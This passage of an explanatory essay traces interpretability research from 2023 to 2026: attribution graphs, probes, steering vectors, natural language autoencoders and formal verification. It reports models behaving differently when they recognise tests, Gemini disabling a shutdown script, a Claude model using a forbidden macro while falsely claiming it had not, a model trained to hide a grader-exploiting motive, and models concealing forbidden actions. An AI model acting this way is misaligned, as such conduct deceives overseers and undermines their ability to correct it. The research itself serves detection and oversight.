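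Segerie also argued that conceptual advances were more urgent, and that people should pursue each safety goal directly rather than expect one field to serve them all. Like Soares earlier that year, he warned that successful interpretability might do harm by helping people build more capable systems. Soares still wanted people to do the research, but Segerie concluded that they should put much more of their effort elsewhere.

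Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because "Big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine" in advance. The history of the microscope supports his view. According to Olah and colleagues, microscopes hardly contributed to science for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. But Ngo's argument would defend any line of basic research equally well, so it doesn't help someone choose between them. One critic of Segerie's post saw a similar problem in it, complaining that he had listed alternatives to interpretability without showing that they were more valuable.

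A longer reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, accepted three of Segerie's general reasons for doubt as valid and tried to answer each. It also argued that a sweeping critique must show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures, so a defender only has to describe reasonably likely futures in which it would. By that standard Segerie probably fails, because even an incomplete tool might reveal a fault that tests had missed, as Pomerleau's pictures of the weights revealed why his van depended on grass. But the standard is much too low for anyone who plans to rely on interpretability as the main evidence that a powerful model is safe, because they need the tool to work in the case they actually face and need to know when it has failed.

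*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes other sceptics, who regard AI as engineering and value results above anything as nebulous as understanding. The moderate ones say only that, at this early stage, gathering evidence in a messy way takes fewer resources than stopping to look for deeper theories. Schank could have said the same in 1981. The essay answers that people who take this view should still hope that others are betting on deeper theories. This is a good reason for a field to support some interpretability research, but it gives no reason to expect results in time for the systems that most need them.

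## 2025 and 2026: complete explanation gives way to partial tools

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was also worried about time. His April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, described a race between understanding AI and the growth of its abilities. He thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems worked.

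He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also bet strongly that within five to ten years it would work like a medical scan. The scan would be very likely to reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness that let users bypass the model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again.

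Three months earlier, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had listed the gaps in the field's methods. It said the methods needed both conceptual and practical improvement before most of the hoped-for benefits could arrive. More than two dozen researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups put their names to it, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Neel Nanda, who had led the work on the addition network and was now at Google DeepMind. By the end of 2026 both men's teams had given up complete reverse-engineering as their main aim.

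### A quarter of the prompts

Amodei's optimism owed a lot to research that Lindsey and his colleagues had published in March 2025. The dictionaries of 2024 listed the features in one layer of a model but did not show how one feature led to another. The new method, the attribution graph, traces those links for one prompt at a time:

1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's neurons. Its units are features, few of which are active at once, and it learns to reproduce what the neurons contribute to the rest of the model.
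2. They run a prompt and record the active features, along with error terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the answer.
4. They discard the weak links, group similar features and draw the rest as a diagram from the words of the prompt to the answer.

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. But when asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be wrong even when it has no reason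 to mislead.

The team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published examples came from that quarter. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours. In a research model with 18 layers, the substitute predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The graphs also did not explain why the attention heads attended to particular earlier words, although that is sometimes the interesting part of the computation. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which people had found a handful by hand. He thought even a small model might hold a billion concepts, while the largest published dictionary had 34 million entries.

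Explaining one prompt in four is a good result for a scientist, who can choose what to study. An inspector has less choice, because dangerous behaviour may well occur on the prompts that remain unexplained.

### A simpler tool wins

Also in March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published a test of sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of the previous year. The task was to detect harmful intent in what users wrote to a chatbot. The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools there is:

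score = *v* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the model's activity in one layer, and *v* and *b* are numbers fitted to labelled examples. A score above zero means "harmful". The team also built probes that took only a few autoencoder features as input instead of the raw activity. It expected these to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier made of readable concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training examples, the way Pomerleau's van had relied on grass.

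The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts that included "jailbreaks", requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. A probe with a single feature could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted them, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the reconstruction had lost information that was useful to the probe.

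The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, complaining mostly about how researchers had been measuring success. For months they had improved the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and the number of active features, but nobody could say what a given amount of remaining error meant in practice. In one discouraging attempt to find out, researchers at OpenAI in 2024 had replaced the activity in one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder of 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

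Sparse autoencoders kept one clear use, which is finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows any facts about the person under discussion. When researchers already know what they are looking for, collecting examples and fitting a probe works better.

### Hendrycks's case against the mechanistic approach

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thought the trouble extended beyond one technique. In May 2025 he and Laura Hiscott published "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability", which reviewed more than a decade of methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed, most recently sparse autoencoders. In another of their examples, from 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The team's explanation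 held only partly when the question format changed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubted that anyone could compress a large model into an explanation a person could grasp without losing what makes the model work. Such a model may take up a terabyte, and the explanation would have to be vastly smaller. They recommended working from the top down, as people do with other complex systems. Researchers would start from a model's behaviour and from patterns of activity across a whole layer, then learn to detect and change those patterns without first accounting for every part.

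In effect, they were betting that large models are Marr's second type of problem, the type with no compact theory. As Marr had warned, failed searches for a theory cannot prove that none exists. The addition network turned out to have a short description that years of testing its answers would not have revealed. But their argument about priorities does not depend on the bet, because even if a full explanation is possible but a long way off, people who have to decide next year whether to release a model must rely on something else.

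### Sonnet 4.5 and the test that stopped working

Anthropic had to make such a decision about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), an outside team, describe the case and draw a lesson from it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which put a model in staged situations where it could do something harmful. The rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, much lower than for earlier models. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action available, so the tests no longer measured how it would behave in a situation it believed was real.

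The obvious remedy is to write more convincing tests, but that gets harder as models get better at spotting them. Lindsey's team changed the model's activity instead. It used a steering vector, which takes one pair of prompts to make:

*v* = activity on a prompt about being tested − activity on a matched prompt about something else

During the alignment tests, the researchers subtracted a multiple of *v* from the activity at every step:

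*x*′ = *x* − *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. This partly suppressed the internal signal of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The researchers knew only that a certain direction in the model's activity went with being tested, and that subtracting it changed what the model did. They did not know which features detected a test, what circuit connected that detection to the model's choice of action, or what else *v* contained, so they had very little of what Olah and his colleagues once meant by understanding. Sparse autoencoders, despite the effort put into them, did no better than this one subtraction. Subtracting a direction is much closer to the top-down work Hendrycks had recommended than to reverse-engineering.

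The 8% figure is uncertain. The suppression was only partial, so the rate might be higher if the model did not recognise tests at all. But steering can also have side effects, so some of the bad behaviour may have come from the steering itself. Several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, which suggests that a model can stop mentioning a test and still recognise it. The experiment did establish that the 0% was worthless as evidence of safety. A flaw in the test had looked like good behaviour, and examining outputs alone might have missed it.

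### Nanda's team changes its aim

Nanda put this case first when he explained his change of mind in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His views had shifted over most of 2025. In May he argued in a blog post that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one layer of defence among several. In September he told an interviewer that the most ambitious version of interpretability he had once dreamed of was "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, dated 1 December, announced that his whole team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely.

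Nanda's team gave technical reasons. Dictionaries still had large errors that showed no sign of going away. Features could be spread over several layers as well as several neurons. When researchers removed one part of a model, other parts could compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads had done, so the removal did not cleanly reveal the part's role. Newer models also wrote long chains of reasoning and used outside tools, so researchers had to explain something far more complicated than a single pass through a network. The team still called the ambitious work one bet among several, and wanted it judged by what it let people do.

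Its alternative is to choose a goal that matters for safety, then find a "proxy task", a test on present models that would show real progress towards it. To prepare for AI with hidden aims, for example, one group can train a hidden aim into a model and another can try to discover it. Researchers should try the simplest methods first and give an open-ended line of inquiry about two weeks to show promise. Explanations also count if they predict something. For example, if a model's refusals depend on one direction in its activity, removing that direction should make the model stop refusing.

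Paul Cohen had asked AI researchers for this kind of prediction in 1991, and Nanda's team had a good example of how it can settle a question. While working through a set of maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added a sentence giving shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied. The team did not need to examine the model's internals for either step.

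Researchers can get good at a proxy task without making progress on the real problem. The team's own example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score very well on a collection of such cases but fail against a model that deceives with any skill. The models used in a proxy task also have to resemble the future systems that people are worried about, and Shah and Yudkowsky's main disagreement in 2021 was over whether today's models do.

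Richard Ngo, who had defended basic interpretability research against Segerie, disliked the general drift towards partial tools. He complained that large parts of the safety field were "not even aspiring" to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment. A milder version of this worry is that researchers who look for principled answers tend to have better ideas than those who look for the easiest partial fix, even if no single discovery ever solves the problem. On this view, the field used to focus too much on principled answers and may now have overcorrected.

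The reply was that several kinds of partial work could each prevent a catastrophe. People can read the reasoning that models write down, build safeguards that hold even if a model is hostile, and use AI to help them judge other AI. None of these solves misalignment in Ngo's sense, but they could still be worth having, just as a seat belt is worth wearing even though it doesn't prevent crashes. The reply is convincing for the systems of the next few years, which such measures may well restrain. It is much less convincing for an AI far more capable than its overseers, which was the case Ngo had in mind. The defenders would need some reason to think that the period of weaker systems will lead safely into the period of stronger ones.

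### Turning activity into sentences

The most striking of the partial tools appeared in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe another model's activity in ordinary English. The method has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

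1. The verbaliser receives the activity *x* from one layer at one token, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activity. Its attempt is *x*′.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a good reconstruction, and corrects the reconstructor whenever it misses.

The score is the share of the variation in activity that survives the round trip:

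share explained = 1 − (average of |*x* − *x*′|²) ÷ (average of |*x* − *x̄*|²)

where *x̄* is the average activity. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The text can score well without being true or even readable. The two networks could invent a private code, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. The researchers prevented this by first training both networks on summaries written by Claude, and this training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score dropped only a little, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

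Some of the descriptions led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of the model's activity mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and in one case before the user had mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. The model seemed to have inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to do a task without macros but used one anyway, and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. Its visible reasoning did not mention this, but the descriptions of its activity referred to misleading a grader.

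Editing the descriptions can also change what a model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally finishes the couplet with "rabbit". The team took the description of the activity at the end of the first line and changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. It then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activity and added the difference to the model's own activity. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though some of the verses were strange.

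### How often the sentences are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser made false statements about the text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. For example, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that contained nothing like it. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Anyone can check a statement about a text by reading the text, but a statement about what a model was planning can't be checked that way, so the researchers look for repeated themes and then try to confirm them by another method.

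They did this when Opus 4.6 used a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had already worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the question. Because the two methods fail in different ways, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

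Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports a harder trial. The company had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive. It fed the model documents about an invented study of biases in the systems that grade AI answers, then trained it to exploit those biases and keep quiet about it. The model put chocolate in its recipes, for example, because the invented study had listed a fondness for chocolate among the biases. An AI agent acting as auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the text descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders.

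That is a large improvement, but the rate is still low. If ten audits were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would find the motive about three times in four (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). But readers of the ten reports would have to work out which one was right, and outside an auditing game nobody has the answer to check against. The tool also didn't help when auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented study, because a plain search for "reward model" found the study almost at once. It did help auditors who could search all the training data, most of whose searching was in the later stages.

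The researchers also used the descriptions to revisit the problem seen with Sonnet 4.5. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's answers and marked the answer if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

| Situation | Share of answers with signs of recognising a test |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test | 26% |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | under 1% |

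In the first of these tests, the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test. Nobody can directly observe whether a model "believes" it is being tested, so the team checked that the measure changed as expected. It fell when Claude rewrote the test questions to look more realistic, and rose or fell when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real. The percentages are less meaningful because they depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. On the blackmail test, the descriptions showed recognition less often than the model's written reasoning did, so the tool missed some recognition that was explicit in the written reasoning.

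A natural language autoencoder is also a black box. It reveals nothing about circuits, and no one can trace which part of the activity led to which sentence. The verbaliser's descriptions might include inferences that are not present in the activity. People therefore have to test it on cases with known answers before trusting it, as they would with any instrument they cannot take apart. Minsky had guessed that the brain copes with its own opacity in much the same way.

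### Monitoring, and Anthropic's change of aim

Such descriptions are of limited use for monitoring a model continuously as it works, because they take so much computation to produce. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. In May Anthropic considered this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

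Some related tools need less computation. The "Jacobian lens" estimates how small changes in a middle layer affect later layers and averages the results over many texts to produce one fixed table of numbers for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activity by its table gives a list of words the model is representing but may not have written. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the method by sorting the activity into clusters, making a table for each and discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. Simple probes need even less computation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat by collecting a reward without doing the task, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding fits what DeepMind had learned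 about probes a year earlier.

By then developers badly needed something of this kind. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what a model wrote, the method that had explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown, was becoming less dependable. Meanwhile models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why.

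Lindsey gave these as reasons for a change that had been under way for a year. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its activity into text was proving feasible. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on its deployed models. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

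Outside assessments are no more confident. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published the day before Lindsey's post, covers monitoring of every kind, from reading outputs to reading activity. It describes how well many of these techniques work, and what their limits are, as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

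### The predictions so far

Researchers on both sides had put enough in writing for a rough score.

| Expectation | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues: complete reverse-engineering is the most promising way to be confident that a model will never deceive | 2022 | Nobody has done it for a leading model, and Anthropic's team has put other work first |
| Segerie: detecting deception from inside a model whose behaviour looks perfect is out of reach | 2023 | Too pessimistic about single cases, right so far about reliable detection |
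| DeepMind's team: probes made of sparse features will cope better with unfamiliar inputs | 2024 | Mostly false, by the team's own account |
| Amodei: interpretability will reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | April 2025 | Almost due, and the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence |
| Amodei: a dependable "MRI for AI" in five to ten years | April 2025 | Not due until 2030 at the earliest |
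| Hendrycks and Hiscott: working from the top down will serve safety better | May 2025 | Largely right so far |
| Nanda's team: incomplete understanding is enough to be useful | December 2025 | Right, on the evidence of the Opus 4.6 and Mythos audits |

Predictions that explanation would be complete, or that it would be useless otherwise, have both done badly. The table is a little unfair to people who expected completeness, because the ambitious programme trained most of the researchers who built the practical tools, and its attribution graphs are still used to check those tools. Amodei's first target also has up to a year left, depending on what he meant by "by 2027". To meet it, the field would have to go from finding a planted motive in about one audit in seven to finding most problems reliably, in models that are more capable and write down less of their reasoning.

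### Those who still want the whole explanation

Leo Gao of OpenAI still thinks complete understanding is worth pursuing, and has tried to achieve it by changing the network. In November 2025, he and his colleagues published work on transformers trained with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero. In the most extreme cases, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a network can connect to only a few others, so training cannot spread a computation over thousands of weak connections.

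The resulting circuits are small enough to draw by hand. One network had to close quoted text in a computer program with the same mark that opened it, single or double. One of its neurons detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end. The network could still do the task when the researchers switched off everything else, but not when they removed these few parts. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that performed equally well.

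In reply to Nanda's team, Gao argued that the ambitious programme can measure its progress by how small a circuit can get while still doing its job. This answers the complaint that the programme is aimless, but not the complaint that it takes too much computing power. The sparse networks needed between a hundred and a thousand times as much as ordinary networks of similar ability, so nobody is going to build a leading model this way. They may be most useful as a source of examples that show researchers what to look for in ordinary networks.

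Nick Cammarata, a co-author of "Zoom In" who now works at Goodfire, thinks ordinary networks do not need untangling. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and other researchers misread the evidence for superposition in real networks. The best-known case was the car detector whose signal seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. If the network had been storing the car signal there, some later neuron should have read it back out, but he found none that did. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training pictures the same. In the last layer, almost no neurons had made sense in the original, while between 99% and 100% were easy to interpret in the new version.

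He found much the same in language models. In a small audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and found that roughly 90% had one main function, while 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In his account, many neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings started with one meaning and gradually extended to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent several years building dictionaries to solve a problem caused largely by poor tools and old designs.

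It is too early to say that he is right. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on the definition of "one job". The toy models of 2022 still show that networks can pack unrelated features together when they have more features than dimensions. The idea has nevertheless drawn attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in the idea during talks about buying or working with Goodfire.

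In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) and its companion piece provided independent support. The companion piece found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, picked out single neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods the pair tested, which are meant to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead.

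Readable neurons would make complete explanation more plausible, but still not very close. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two sides, so the unexplained 2% to 4% is roughly 100,000 items. The list of explained ones would be far shorter than a list of the model's 32 billion weights, but much too long for anyone to read, and it would contain little about how they act together. Cammarata's answer is to have AI agents run the experiments in bulk. People would then rely on one set of networks to understand another.

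## 2023 to 2026: the continued search for guarantees and theories

Other researchers wanted a guarantee and thought they could get one without explaining the networks. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof was the only path to controllable general AI. A year later they and fifteen others, including Stuart Russell and the neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, set out a fuller plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They proposed to surround an AI with formal verification, which means mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. They wanted theorems about what a particular system would do to its surroundings, whereas MIRI had looked for theorems about how an ideal agent should reason.

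They thought that testing alone could never justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compared AI with bridges, writing that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

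### A guarantee for a reservoir

The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that the AI violates it.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir above a town:

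1. World model: each hour the water level changes from *h* to *h* + inflow − release. The inflow can be anything from 0 to 0.5 metres, and the gates can release up to 0.6 metres.
2. Specification: the level never goes above 10 metres.
3. Verifier: it approves a release only if *h* + 0.5 − release ≤ 10.

At a level of 9.8 metres, the verifier approves a release of 0.3 metres but rejects 0.2, because a wet hour could then bring the water to 10.1. An acceptable release always exists, because the gates can release 0.5 metres, which is enough even at exactly 10 metres. If the level starts at or below 10 metres, it therefore never rises above 10.

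The AI that proposes the releases could be a network with billions of weights. Dalrymple and colleagues stressed that such a guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". This is an unusual approach to assurance because people have to understand the surroundings and the check but not the AI. The group also suggested that a readable model of the world may be easier to write than a readable AI, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a method for playing it well. Chess is a convenient example, though, because people invented its rules, which they did not do for a river.

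Each part of the reservoir's guarantee can fail. The world model is wrong if a storm brings 0.7 metres in an hour, or if a gate jams. Dalrymple and colleagues gave a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, the specification holds for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With *ε* at one in 100,000 per hour, the figure for a year of 8,760 hours is about 0.92, so there may be an 8% chance of a flood even if the proof is flawless. The value of *ε* must come from experience or judgement, because the proof can't supply it.

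The specification omits a lower limit on the water level, so the AI could empty the reservoir and leave the town without drinking water. Such an omission is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but a system that searches hard for ways to meet its targets is likely to find omissions that nobody noticed. The verifier may have a bug or, more often in practice, fail to find a proof in the time available. For such cases the group wanted a simpler backup controller, which would also take over if observations began to contradict the world model.

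This gets much harder when the surroundings include people. A proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a model of what people do with advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested listing a range of ways a person might behave and requiring the proof to cover all of them. They cited Vanessa Kosoy's mathematics, among other work, as a tool for this. But a narrow range may leave out the person asking, and hardly any advice will pass if the range is wide. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the plan, asked how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology".

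### What a proof covered on Mars

Andrew Dickson (2024) made the fullest criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the world. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to guarantee that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself, or what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

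Dickson also thought that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed a system that checks orders for synthetic DNA and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson argued that to predict how a new virus will affect someone, you would have to simulate a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes.

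One commenter objected that the plan also included narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, since checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating bodies. But a list of known pathogens is little help against a new one, which an advanced AI might design. Another reader, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience. But complete laws are not always usable, as Pentland and Fischler had noted of quantum mechanics.

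Dalrymple and colleagues' better reply was that an AI can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires predicting the world well. So if the danger is real, they argued, good enough world models are possible. The argument shows that accurate prediction is possible, but a guarantee requires a model that people can check, and Breiman's random forests had predicted well without giving anyone a readable model.

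Dickson was less convincing when he treated the plan as a demand for certainty. The group's definition also allows a limit on the probability of harm, which is closer to what bridge engineers work with. He would answer that bridge engineers have estimates rather than guarantees, and that their estimates come mostly from how earlier bridges performed, a kind of record that doesn't exist for an AI unlike any before it.

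### Proving what a tiny network does

The reservoir's verifier checks one output at a time, without using any information about how the AI works. Another way to get a guarantee is to prove something about the whole network from its weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very simple networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no feed-forward layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

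The researchers first worked out how the networks did it. The head pays far more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, so 50 gets about 3.4 times the attention of 49 and 40 times that of 47. It then copies whatever it attends to. Next, the researchers looked for proofs of statements of this form:

share of all 64⁴ inputs that the network gets right ≥ *b*

Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights that produces *b*, together with an argument that the calculation can never give too high a figure. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of calculation. The team devised 102 such strategies, of which these are representative:

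| Strategy | Knowledge of the mechanism | Operations | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Some | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Most | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one trick | Slightly less | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Brute force means running the network on all 16.8 million inputs. This gives the exact answer without requiring any understanding of the network, but each extra number in the input multiplies the work by more than 64, so it is infeasible for anything much larger.

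The cubic proof saves work because the head blends the numbers it attends to into a weighted average. Take the input 50, 12, 31, 20. The researchers proved that the network must get this input right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right. These are all the inputs that have 50 as the largest number and 20 as the last, with the remaining places filled using only 50, 20 and either 12 or 31. The calculation therefore has to cover combinations of three different numbers rather than four. The sub-cubic proofs also treat all sufficiently small numbers together, which is possible because attention depends on how large a number is and hardly at all on which number comes last.

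A shorter proof requires more knowledge because researchers can safely skip a check only if they know how it would have come out. They must assume the worst about anything they can't explain. Wang and colleagues filled such gaps with averages in their work on GPT-2, but that isn't possible in a proof.

A proof that considers the parts of a network separately can guarantee much less than is true. Suppose two parts contribute to an answer, which is right if their total is positive. For one input they contribute 10 and −9, and for another −10 and 11. The total is 1 both times, so the network is right both times. A proof that considers the parts separately has to add the lowest value of each, −10 and −9, and can guarantee only that the total is at least −19. Someone who knows that one part rises as the other falls can consider them together and prove a bound much closer to the true total. A trick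 of this kind raised the average guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

Gross and colleagues also estimated how much each proof left unexplained by counting the values someone would still have to look up after accepting the explanation. Brute force left about a billion such values, and the cubic proof about 16,000. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The method can therefore grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using it this way. The test is strict because a wrong explanation can't produce a good guarantee, even if it sounds convincing.

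The method does not scale well, because small errors accumulate. To get a shorter proof, the researchers replaced several tables of weights, which the network multiplies together, with simpler, slightly inaccurate versions. In practice the errors mostly cancelled, but the researchers could not explain why, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors all added up in the same direction. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. Similarly, a hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but a proof that doesn't use their independence must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspected that often no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small. They suggested settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would be easier to find but would no longer be proofs.

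Even the best of these guarantees is far from sufficient for safety, because it covers only average accuracy on random inputs. A network guaranteed to be right 95% of the time may still be wrong on exactly the inputs an attacker chooses.

### A theory of training

A guarantee for a finished network also comes late, after somebody has paid to train it. Britain's AISI is supporting work on a theory that would predict what training produces. Its research agenda on the subject, *Learning Theory*, warns that without such a theory "we are essentially building AGI through trial-and-error". One of the agenda's open questions is why batch normalisation works so well, which Rahimi gave as his example of alchemy in 2017.

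AISI's agenda starts from the problem that a model may rely on patterns that don't hold outside its training data, as when an image classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass fails to recognise a cow on a beach. AISI wants to know which training choices favour honest behaviour, and whether it could detect a change for the worse from a few measurements made during training.

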